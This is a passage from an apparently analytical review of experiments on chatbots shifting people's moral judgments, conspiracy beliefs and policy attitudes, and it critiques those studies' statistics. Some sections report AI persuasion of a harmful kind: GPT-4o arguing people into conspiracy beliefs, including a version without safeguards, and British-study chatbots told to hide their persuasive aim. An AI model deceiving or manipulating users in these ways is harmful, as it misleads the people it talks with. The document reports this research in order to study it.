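| Legal, regulated prostitution | −0.32 | −0.33 |
| Any method of interrogating terrorists, including torture | −0.31 | −0.27 |
| Government surveillance | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Compulsory military service | −0.24 | −0.22 |
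| Legal euthanasia | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Ban on private firearms | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Enforced quarantine | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Death penalty | −0.20 (not significant) | −0.30 |

On a 0–100 scale, the effects on agreement would amount to about 3 to 9 points. The utilitarian chatbot clearly shifted utilitarian inclination but, as the researchers had predicted, had no significant indirect effect on agreement with any policy. Even in their own analysis, then, a change in moral inclination carried over to policy views for only one of the two chatbots.

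An indirect effect also does not tell us whether a group's opinions changed. For the deontological chatbot, the total effect on a policy is

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect through D + indirect effect through U.

The paper's main text reports only indirect effects and leaves the full mediation results to a supplement. Indirect effects alone cannot support the paper's conclusion that the conversations "reshaped" people's judgments about policies, because a direct effect can cancel them out. If the indirect effect through D is −0.5, the one through U is zero and the direct effect is +0.5, the chatbot has made no difference to the average rating. The simplest test is to compare the average ratings of the randomly assigned groups, which gives the total effect.

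A further problem with the second step is that the researchers randomised the chatbots but not the moral inclinations. For abortion, the reported figures imply that a person who scored one standard deviation higher on deontological inclination agreed with the policy about 0.8 units less, other things being equal. But Conway and Gawronski found that more religious people have higher deontological scores, and religious people were already more likely to oppose abortion and euthanasia before they used the chatbot. The analysis multiplies the chatbot's effect on the dilemmas by the relation between inclination and policy views. It therefore assumes that someone whom a chatbot has briefly made more deontological would adopt the policy views of someone who has long been that way.

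A preference for doing nothing could produce a similar relation. In the dilemmas, rejecting harm means declining to act, and all 11 policies would have introduced something new. Someone who tends to say no will score high on D and reject the policies, whatever she thinks about moral rules. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) defends a later method, the CNI model, in which a third score measures the general preference for inaction. Process dissociation mixes that preference into the other two scores. The table fits this explanation quite well, since the estimated effect is negative for policies as different as abortion rights, the death penalty, gun control and torture. Lyu and colleagues could reply that they predicted exactly this wariness of action, but it would still be a different finding from a new commitment to moral rules.

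In Study 2, participants in the chatbot groups judged each dilemma right after discussing it, and their moral inclination scores came from those judgments. The scores may therefore reflect how readily participants went along with the chatbot as much as any outlook they took away from the conversation.

The chatbots may also have discussed topics closer to the policies than Lyu and colleagues suggest. They stress that the chatbots did not discuss political agendas, but the standard set of dilemmas includes cases about abortion, torture and vaccination. If the study used that set, participants had just discussed the subjects of three of the policies. The two largest indirect effects are on abortion and vaccination, where an argument about the dilemma may simply have carried over to the closely related policy.

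Some of the estimates are also fragile. Of the 21 significant indirect effects, 8 have a 95 per cent interval that ends within 0.03 of zero. The researchers preregistered both studies in October 2024, but they mistakenly specified a multilevel mediation analysis that did not suit their data and replaced it with a simpler one. This correction was reasonable and does not affect the randomised comparison of dilemma scores.

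### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether people adopt a chatbot's moral outlook or only its verdicts by preparing 20 pairs of dilemmas and having each participant discuss ten of them, chosen at random. One group would talk with a deontological chatbot, one with a utilitarian chatbot, and a third would serve as an active control. Everyone would judge all the dilemmas alone before the conversations, a day later, two weeks later and several months later. If judgements of the undiscussed dilemmas shifted as much as those of the discussed ones, and stayed shifted, participants would plausibly have internalised the outlook. If only judgements of the discussed dilemmas shifted, participants would have kept the verdicts without the outlook. The researchers would also have to follow up people who stopped partway through the conversations, so that receptive participants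 did not dominate the later results.

Participants would answer the policy questions in a separate session, some days after the last conversation. Half the questions should propose a new policy and half the repeal of an existing one, so that a general reluctance to change anything would not be mistaken for a moral principle. The main result would be the difference between the groups' average ratings. The study would need about 390 people per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect of *d* = 0.2. Study 2, with 85 to 97 per group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more.

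Such an experiment still could not prove that policy opinions changed because moral outlooks had changed, since the chatbots might affect policy opinions in some other way. For the survey averages, how the change happens matters less than the total effect, which random assignment would measure directly.

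## Five-minute conversations about everyday wrongs

Lyu and colleagues gave each chatbot a fixed moral outlook, regardless of the participant's views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (April 2026), Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong instead had the chatbot push against each participant's first answer. They conclude that five minutes of conversation changed people's moral ratings and that the changes had grown two weeks later. The evidence for the immediate change is fairly good, but the evidence that it lasted is weak, because ratings would have drifted in the same directions without any chatbot.

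The 53 participants, young adults recruited at the university, judged eight mild wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, a man loudly insulting his wife's cooking, and a teacher rapping a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. They had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment the culprit deserved. After rating each act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking Chinese and reading its replies, and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, a directive chatbot discussed the act itself, and for the other four, a neutral chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

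The directive chatbot tried to lower first ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. To lower a rating, it brought up points such as pressure on the culprit, missing information or reversible damage. To raise one, it brought up foreseeable harm, the duties of the culprit's role and the alternatives he had ignored. It had to make these points through questions and comparisons.

The researchers tested 80 acts on 42 other people and picked these eight because the average ratings of these eight lay near the middle of the scale. Those people were not very sure of their judgments, with an average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9 for each act. Ratings of such acts can move in either direction, but the acts are a poor test of the paper's larger claim about "foundational moral values", because someone who changes her mind about a rude husband may have no foundational value at stake.

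### How far the ratings moved

| Acts | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The strict row has fewer people because many participants never rated a discussed act below 5. Converted from the 1–9 scale to a 0–100 scale, the lenient average fell from 81 before the conversation to 75 right after it and 73 two weeks later, while the strict average rose from 27 to 43 and then 46. Neither average crossed the midpoint, and neither changed significantly between the second and third measurements.

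The paper's effect sizes look far larger. For the strict direction, it reports a Cohen's *d* of 1.576 right after the conversation and 2.269 two weeks later, although the abstract gives the second figure as 2.069. These numbers do not fit the paper's significance tests. If 26 people had shifted by an average of 2.269 standard deviations, the *p*-value would be far below one in a million, but the researchers report 0.008. The *p*-values do fit if the printed figures are actually the standard deviations of people's changes. The researchers should have divided the average change by these standard deviations. That gives a *d* of 0.79 right after the conversation and 0.65 two weeks later for the strict direction, and 0.61 and 0.64 for the lenient direction. The researchers' claim that the effect grew stronger "in terms of effect size" therefore seems to rest on a mistake.

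Even the corrected values are hard to compare with those of other experiments, because each is a shift divided by the spread of changes in people's average ratings over several acts. In the pilot, ratings of a single act had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Dividing the immediate shifts by that instead gives a *d* of about 0.2 towards leniency and 0.5 towards strictness.

### Ratings that drift back by themselves

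Suppose 300 people all believe the manager's favouritism deserves a 5, but their hurried answers are equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7. About 100 of them will say 7. When asked again, those 100 will split evenly between 3, 5 and 7, so their average will fall to 5. The average of the 100 who first said 3 will rise to 5 in the same way. Nobody has changed their mind, and the average of the whole group is 5 both times. But if a chatbot had tried to lower the ratings of those who first said 7 and raise the ratings of those who first said 3, it would appear to have succeeded with both groups.

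In the Hong Kong experiment, the chatbot pushed ratings in the direction that regression to the mean would tend to move them anyway. The average first rating was between 5 and 6, so ratings of 6 or more would tend to fall and ratings of 4 or less would tend to rise. The chatbot argued the high ratings down and the low ratings up. A first rating of exactly 5 was the only one that did not determine which way the chatbot argued.

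*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) showed that regression to the mean can look like social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, a computer generated a fake rating from other students, which was usually lower than the participant's if hers was high and higher if hers was low. The students never saw these fake ratings, but when they rated the faces again half an hour later, they appeared to conform to the group under the standard analysis (*p* < 0.001). The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

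How much regression to expect depends on how consistently people answer. If the spread of ratings stays the same, then

expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average),

where the average is that of all first ratings and *r* is the correlation between the two occasions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and found an *r* of 0.66. Almost half the ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points on a seven-point scale. Participants who said that they had changed their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a sixth of those changes.

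With this *r* and the control acts' average of 5.58, an act first rated 7.48 should later get

5.58 + 0.66 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 6.83.

The actual average after two weeks was 6.81, so regression alone could account for nearly all of the lenient shift. In the strict direction, where the 26 people's control average was 5.40, the formula predicts a rise from 3.19 to 3.94, about half of the actual rise to 4.67. These figures are only illustrative, because judgments of rude husbands may be more or less stable than judgments of runaway trolleys. If *r* were 0.8, the lenient forecast would be 7.10, and the remaining 0.3 points of the fall could be due to the chatbot.

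### The comparison that is missing

Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting the control acts into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Right after the unrelated conversations, ratings had not changed significantly for either set, whereas ratings of the discussed acts had moved in the intended directions. The difference was significant for both high initial ratings (*p* = 0.045) and low ones (*p* = 0.008). This is reasonable evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect, although the result for high ratings is only just significant.

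Two weeks later, the control acts with high first ratings had now fallen (*p* = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression, while the discussed acts had stayed roughly where the conversation left them. The researchers read this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the control acts and the discussed acts had narrowed. If the chatbot's effect had lasted in full and regression had come on top of it, the discussed acts should have fallen as much as the control acts over the two weeks, but they fell significantly less (*p* = 0.033).

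In an invented example of what could have happened, ratings of the discussed acts fall from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of matching control acts stay at 7.5 after the conversation, then fall to 6.9. This fits the pattern the researchers report, with ratings of the discussed acts falling mostly at once and those of the control acts falling only later. Yet the chatbot's effect, the difference between the two sets of ratings, shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 points.

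One could test whether this happened by comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up in discussed acts with the same change in control acts that began at a similar level. The researchers compared the first rating with the second, and the second with the follow-up, but did not make this comparison. They also don't report the averages for the two sets of control acts, which would let readers make it themselves. The researchers could still do so with their existing data.

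They do compare discussed and control acts over the whole two weeks, using what they call a persuasion index, and find a difference (*p* = 0.043). For a discussed act, the index is the change in the chatbot's direction divided by the first rating. For a control act, it is just the change divided by the first rating. When high ratings fall and low ratings rise, both changes count as persuasion for discussed acts but largely cancel out for control acts. The index therefore does not distinguish regression to the mean from lasting influence.

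Regression toward the mean does not always explain the whole shift. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, repeated the experiment on faces with 54 women, half of whom saw the group's opinion. The other half again seemed to conform to opinions they had never seen, but the women who saw them moved significantly further. Schnuerch and colleagues then used the first ratings of the women without feedback to predict how much each rating would regress, and subtracted that amount from the changes of the women with feedback. After a similar correction, a lasting effect might well remain in Hong Kong too, particularly in the strict direction, where the shift was larger.

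In an interview with *AI Era*, from the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao, senior researcher Benjamin Becker said that participants judged the manager's favouritism less harshly after talking to the chatbot and held a similar view two weeks later. This matches the ratings, but because the comparison is missing, it is unclear how much the chatbot contributed to the later view. The researchers also contrast the two weeks with an earlier finding that conformity to other people fades within about three days. This contrast means little until they have removed the effect of regression to the mean from their own result.

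### Persuasion or a second thought

The immediate effect may partly reflect extra time to think, because participants never discussed the control acts. Thirteen seconds is not long to decide how wrong it is for a judge to take a case in which he knows the defendant. After five minutes discussing that case, a participant may replace a hasty 8 with a more considered 7, whichever side the chatbot takes. A participant who talks about cats and dogs instead has no reason to reconsider and can repeat the 8 she remembers giving.

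Extra thought could hardly explain why two groups moved in opposite directions in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, since people were assigned to chatbots at random. It could explain the shifts here, because their direction depended on the first answer. If hasty answers are often too extreme, reflection will lower the high ones and raise the low ones. The conversation would then bring forward the regression that the control acts showed two weeks later.

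Choosing the direction at random for every act would have solved both problems. Among acts first rated 7, ratings would then regress toward the mean equally, and people would give the acts equal thought, whether the chatbot argued for leniency or strictness. Any difference between the two groups would be due to its arguments. The conversations about acts first rated exactly 5 are a small version of this test, but the researchers do not report those results separately. Alternatively, a third chatbot could have discussed the acts without taking a side.

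### Wrong, but how much punishment?

Judging an act wrong is different from wanting someone punished for it. If two equally drunk drivers lose control on an icy road, and one hits a tree while the other kills a child, many people will say both behaved equally badly but the second deserves a much heavier sentence. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested this with short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding, and the versions varied in whether she wanted to burn his hand, expected to, and actually did. Whether the harm occurred explained 3 per cent of the variation in wrongness ratings and 20 per cent in punishment ratings.

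Judgments of wrongness and punishment can also change separately. In an experiment on accidental harm in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, participants told to share the victim's pain wanted more punishment but did not think the act more wrong. Malle (2021) concludes in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, that punishment is a response that builds on earlier judgments of wrongness and blame, rather than just another moral judgment.

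In Hong Kong, the effects on punishment were small and inconsistent. With both directions combined, the chatbot had a modest effect right after the conversation (*p* = 0.026) and no detectable effect two weeks later (*p* = 0.624). When it argued for strictness, average punishment rose from 3.23 before the conversation to 3.94 right after it and 4.25 two weeks later, but the rise was significant only at the follow-up. When it argued for leniency, the averages were 6.52, 6.35 and 6.23, and no change was significant. Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence was specific to judgments of immorality. They suggest this was because their instructions to the chatbot mentioned only those ratings, and because punishment is a distinct response.

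Cushman's results only partly support that explanation. What Jenny wanted and expected explained 83 per cent of the variation in wrongness judgments and 68 per cent of the variation in punishment judgments. A chatbot that persuades someone that the manager acted under pressure, or did not know how badly his relative worked, should therefore soften both judgments. Average punishment ratings did move in the same directions as average immorality ratings, but about half as far. The researchers compared each kind of rating with the control acts but did not compare the two kinds with each other, so they have not shown that the chatbot affected them differently.

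Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. The rule selected acts by their immorality ratings, so chance errors in those ratings would make later ratings move closer to the average. The punishment ratings played no part in the selection, so they would regress less.

The distinction matters for moral indicators because the surveys behind them typically ask whether something like divorce is justifiable, not what should happen to people who do it. A chatbot could therefore shift the average answer by changing judgments of wrongness, without changing views on punishment.

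### Did participants notice?

Participants rated the directive and the neutral chatbot as about equally likeable (*p* = 0.119) and equally convincing (*p* = 0.434). Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. But with 53 participants, these non-significant results do not rule out modest differences. Neither rating measured awareness, since people can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still find it likeable and convincing. It is also unclear what participants meant when they rated how convincing a chat about cats and dogs had been.

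Participants had some reason to be suspicious. They rated an act, spent five minutes with a chatbot that kept raising considerations on one side, and then saw the same questions again. Anyone who guessed the purpose could also guess which way to change their answer. The neutral conversations don't correct for this, because they gave no hint of a desired answer.

Participants may still have missed the influence, just as people in the trolley experiments underestimated the effect of advice. The researchers could have checked by asking, after the last round, what participants thought the study was about, and then whether the chatbot had been trying to make them stricter or more lenient about each act they had discussed.

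## Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs, and the 2026 correction

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change people's minds for months concerns conspiracy theories, which are factual beliefs rather than moral attitudes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reports that an eight-minute conversation reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent and that the change lasted two months. The researchers corrected their data in 2026, but the main result appears to hold, and later experiments support it. The implications of this result for moral attitudes are less clear, because the chatbot seems to have persuaded people mainly with evidence, and evidence can settle only some moral disagreements.

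### Arguing with people about their own theories

Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy beliefs to meet needs, such as for certainty or control, and expected facts to have little effect on those beliefs. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they did not address each believer's own reasons. They therefore asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50.

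The researchers then randomly assigned 60 per cent of participants to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their stated reasons and tried to talk them out of the theory. The rest, as an active control, discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) describes a participant who doubted that aircraft could have brought down the twin towers, because burning jet fuel is not hot enough to melt steel. The chatbot replied that the fuel can reach 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, at which steel loses its strength without melting.

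| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect compared with the control group | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95 per cent interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Fall in belief after debunking | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief after an unrelated chat | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The 20 per cent reduction is a share of people's initial belief, so the change in points is smaller. In Study 1, 27 per cent of the treated group finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Most people therefore still believed their theory afterwards, but with less confidence. The values of *d* imply a standard deviation of only about 15 points, probably because the researchers excluded people who began below 50. The same shift would give a smaller *d* in a sample that included disbelievers.

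As in the Hong Kong experiment, people were included in the analysis because their first rating was high, so regression to the mean would tend to lower their later ratings. But here the control group had to meet the same condition, and its belief hardly fell. The difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that the conversations weakened belief.

Belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. Participants in Study 1 rated 15 well-known theories before and after the conversation. Their ratings of the theories they initially believed fell by 9.4 points after a debunking conversation and 3.3 points after an unrelated one. The fall in the control group looks like regression to the mean, which leaves about 6 points as the effect of the debunking. In Study 2, treated participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Their willingness to join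 a protest in support of it was low at the start and did not change significantly.

### Who was still less convinced after two months

The claim that the effect lasts depends on Study 1 alone, because only its participants answered again after 10 days and after two months. Fourteen per cent of them missed the follow-up. If the same share applies to the corrected sample of 748 people, about 640 answered again, including about 385 who had discussed their theory with the chatbot.

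Costello and colleagues found no significant change in belief between the end of the conversation and either follow-up. At two months the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.2 to 2.3. This comparison appears to follow the treated group over time. As in the Hong Kong experiment, it could therefore miss a shrinking gap between the groups if the control group's ratings fell.

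Under the stricter assumption that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect was 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate one. If the absent 14 per cent contributed nothing, the people who answered showed an effect of about 12.7 / 0.86 = 14.8 points, or 88 per cent of the original. For the other theories that participants had believed, the gap between the groups was 5.3 points after two months, down from about 6.1, which is again 88 per cent. The effect may have faded somewhat, but most of it remained. Two follow-ups also come closer to establishing a lasting effect than the single follow-ups in the experiments on moral judgments, although two months is still short compared with how long beliefs can last.

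Other corrections written by AI have faded sooner. Washington University's news service reports an experiment with 4,293 registered voters, some of whom read an AI-generated article warning against a false election rumour (WashU, 2026). The article lowered their confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, but the effect was smaller a week later. The researchers chose the rumours, and the articles could not respond to a reader's own reasons for believing them.

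### The correction

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while a journal investigates it. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the manuscript and the analysis, and a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. These problems made it hard for others to reproduce some of the reported values. The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis and said its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it published the notice.

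An attentive reader could have found part of the inconsistency in the manuscript, which says that 1,190 people began Study 1 and lists how many dropped out or failed each criterion. Subtracting all of them leaves 753, but the manuscript reports 774.

The corrected data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, dates from 29 September 2026. It contains 2,094 screened participants (748 from Study 1 and 1,346 from Study 2), of whom 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original paper had 2,190 participants. The archive's summary still gives the fall in belief as about 20 per cent, lasting two months. The archive also replaces the manuscript's robust standard errors with a simpler kind, which affects the precision of the estimates but not their size. The 16.8-point and 12.3-point figures and the follow-up figures come from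 the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ somewhat.

They probably don't differ much. The sample size changed by only about 4 per cent, though more people than that may have been added or removed. The screening criteria also concerned what people wrote and answered before the conversation, so applying them inconsistently changes who is counted but should not make the treated and control groups systematically different. The exclusions in the first trolley experiment could have done so.

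Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no effect sizes, so these experiments support the direction of the finding but provide little evidence of its size.

The researchers also put the chatbot on a public website. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61 per cent of the visitors who finished a conversation became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain. There was no control group, so these figures cannot confirm the chatbot's effect. The visitors were also unusually well educated and mostly Democrats. About a third of visitors refused to let researchers use their data, and Dollman notes that they may be the people researchers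 would most like to study.

### What happens without evidence

The same three researchers then tested which features of the conversation mattered. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the conversation. The effect persisted when the chatbot said it aimed to change people's minds, when participants had to debate it, when it was brief, and when it offered information without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the chatbot had to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

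A later version, *Just the Facts* (2026), describes the instruction behind that null result. The chatbot was not allowed to use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations. In one conversation, it told a participant that the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein "resonates with our desire for justice and our fear of unchecked power". The participant's belief score was 100 both before and after the conversation.

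Since this instruction removed reasoning along with facts, the result cannot show whether people need the facts or the reasoning to change their minds. Each version also had only about 160 participants, too few to rule out a small effect of persuasion without evidence. The researchers also found that reasoning was the only one of the chatbot's tactics that significantly explained the change in belief, and that people who felt persuaded usually credited the evidence. These findings are weaker support, because the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics within each conversation, and the trolley experiments showed how poorly people report what influenced them.

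In the trolley experiments, by contrast, a bare recommendation worked about as well as one with an argument. An advisor has no facts to add to the trolley problem, but can teach something new to a person who believes that jet fuel cannot weaken steel. Whether the speaker is a human or an AI again seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked on participants who thought they were talking to a human.

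If chatbots persuade mainly through evidence, they should be less persuasive when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested one in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when investigators still knew little. The conversations reduced belief (*d* = 0.38) among 789 people, some of whom thought the attempt was staged and others that it was an inside job. The researchers repeated the experiment after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that, across both events, belief fell by about 7 points compared with the control group, roughly half the effect on older theories.

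When facts were scarce, the chatbot relied more on warnings against jumping to conclusions, so careful reasoning may persuade people even without much new information. A fact sheet with 15 referenced statements about the event had only a fifth to a seventh of the chatbot's effect. Facts seem to help most when they answer a person's own reasons for a belief.

After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the attempt would be concealed. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less conclusive, and the 2026 version of the paper calls the evidence of carry-over to later events "suggestive".

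### Persuading people that a conspiracy is real

The same kind of conversation can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it, which avoids the Hong Kong experiment's problem with regression to the mean.

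In the first of three experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour went from 49 to 99. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, as the standard model raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9 in the second experiment. Participants also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. However, in the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 8 per cent when it argued in favour.

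These results qualify the claim that evidence changes minds. People responded to what looked like evidence, and many could not tell in a few minutes whether it was sound. In the third experiment, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, so true claims have an advantage when the chatbot must be accurate. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to slightly below its starting point. Because every misled participant received that correction immediately, the experiments cannot show how long a false belief would have lasted.

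### From a false belief to a moral attitude

As in the factory farming example, a new fact can change a moral verdict without changing the value behind it, but only if the verdict depended on that fact. Two people may tell a survey that divorce is never justifiable, one because she thinks it damages children and the other because he thinks marriage vows bind for life. Convincing evidence that children usually cope well would give only her a reason to change her answer.

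Changing a belief won't always change the moral judgment associated with it, though. Someone who dislikes a group may accept stories that justify the dislike, and giving up one story then leaves the dislike in place. Even when a belief supports an attitude, the attitude may outlast it because other beliefs support it too.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, provides the closest test of whether an attitude changes when a belief weakens. In January 2025, the researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, argued against the theory with one group and discussed working from home with a second group, which served as an active control. A third group also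 discussed working from home, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This message revealed what the researchers hoped to find without giving counterevidence. All participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. Favourability towards a group is much closer to a moral attitude than a belief about who shot Kennedy is, though it is not quite one, since it does not evaluate an act, practice or policy.

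Belief fell by 13.1 points compared with the control group (*d* = 0.64) and by 9.3 compared with the group that only read the message. Average favourability hardly changed, rising by 0.95 points compared with the control group (95 per cent interval −0.6 to 2.5). Favourability therefore rose by about 0.07 points for each point that belief fell, and by only 0.19 even at the top of the interval.

The effect differed with participants' initial favourability, as the researchers had planned to examine. Among the 266 who had rated Jews below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group (*d* = 0.45). Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, because both groups began below 50. Participants who already saw Jews favourably may have had little prejudice for the correction to remove. A gain of 7.3 points among 22 per cent of people would alone raise the overall average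 by 1.6 points. Rabb and colleagues found a smaller overall rise, so there is no sign that anyone else became more favourable.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49 per cent of the change in belief remained, as did 53 per cent of the change in favourability among the initially unfavourable. The estimates come from a regression that predicts each person's later rating from the rating right after the conversation, with the first rating held constant. They interpret the coefficient on the rating right after the conversation as the share of the change that persisted.

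This method can find persistence where there was no influence to begin with. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, every rating is a stable opinion plus random error, and any two of a person's ratings correlate at *r*. The coefficient is then

*b* = *r* / (1 + *r*),

which is 0.44 when *r* is 0.8. It is positive because two imprecise measurements of an opinion predict the third better than one does. The estimate of 53 per cent for favourability has an interval from 39 to 69 per cent, which includes that value. The simpler comparison of the treated and control groups at the follow-up still showed a significant effect on belief, but none on favourability among the initially unfavourable. So the correction of the factual belief lasted at least in part, while it remains unknown whether the change in attitude did. With only 266 people in three groups, the experiment could easily have missed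 a modest lasting effect.

The conspiracy experiments offer little guidance on judgments about ultimate values, such as whether one person may be sacrificed to save five. The chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study did change people's verdicts on dilemmas whose facts were fixed, and the verdicts still differed two weeks later. But those chatbots had no factual error to correct, so the fact that corrections to conspiracy beliefs lasted two months is no reason to expect the new verdicts to last as long. Deep convictions may also be harder to shift. Among people who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world, the original experiments found an effect of only 5.8 points, with a confidence interval that reached almost to zero.

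False beliefs about facts can change moral judgments, just as true ones can. If a chatbot convinced many people of the false claim that divorce ruins most children's lives, fewer of them would say in a survey that divorce is justifiable, even though they valued children and freedom as much as before.

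## Large experiments on policy attitudes

Policy views depend on values as well as facts, so they are closer to moral attitudes than conspiracy beliefs are. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how far chatbots can move such views. On average, a conversation moved British adults' views by about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, less than half of the effect remained. The changes that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

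### Design of the British studies

The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this counts people once for each study they joined. Going by the recruitment platform's account numbers, 42,357 different people took part.

Each participant received one of 707 policy statements at random, for instance that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and combined the three into one score. Participants also explained their view in writing.

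Most people then talked with a directive chatbot, which was instructed to increase their support for the statement even if they already agreed with it. It was also told not to reveal this aim. The control group mostly chatted about unrelated topics such as cats, dogs or phones, though in the first study some read a non-political text instead. Participants earned their fee after two turns and could continue for up to ten. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants gave the same three ratings again.

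To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

final attitude = *a* + *b* × treated + *c* × first attitude + error,

where "treated" is 1 for people whom the chatbot tried to persuade and 0 for the control group. The effect is *b*, the difference in final attitude between people who started from the same place. Random assignment would make a plain comparison of the two groups fair as well, but including the first attitude removes much of the noise.

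The chatbot always argued for the statement, whatever the participant's first rating, so regression to the mean affected both groups alike and could not be mistaken for persuasion, unlike in the Hong Kong study. Between 2 and 4 per cent of people dropped out after assignment, slightly more in some groups than others. When the researchers assumed that these people had kept their first attitude, the main results barely changed.

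### How far opinions moved

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.4 to 8.6 points in each of the three studies. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, moved them by 11.4 points in one study and 10.5 in another, and xAI's Grok-3 moved them by 9.1. The smallest of the 19 models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, moved them by about 1 point, which could be chance. Across all conversations on the wider set of 697 statements, attitudes moved by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 among people who at first disagreed with the statement. Those people had more room to move, since someone who already supports a policy at 90 can rise by only 10 points.

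Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far a system designed purely to persuade could shift attitudes. They trained a statistical model to predict the attitude change from each combination of chatbot, instructions and extra training, then picked the 500 conversations with the largest predicted change. The prediction for each conversation came from data that excluded it, so a conversation could not be picked just because its own result happened to be large. The effect in those 500 conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

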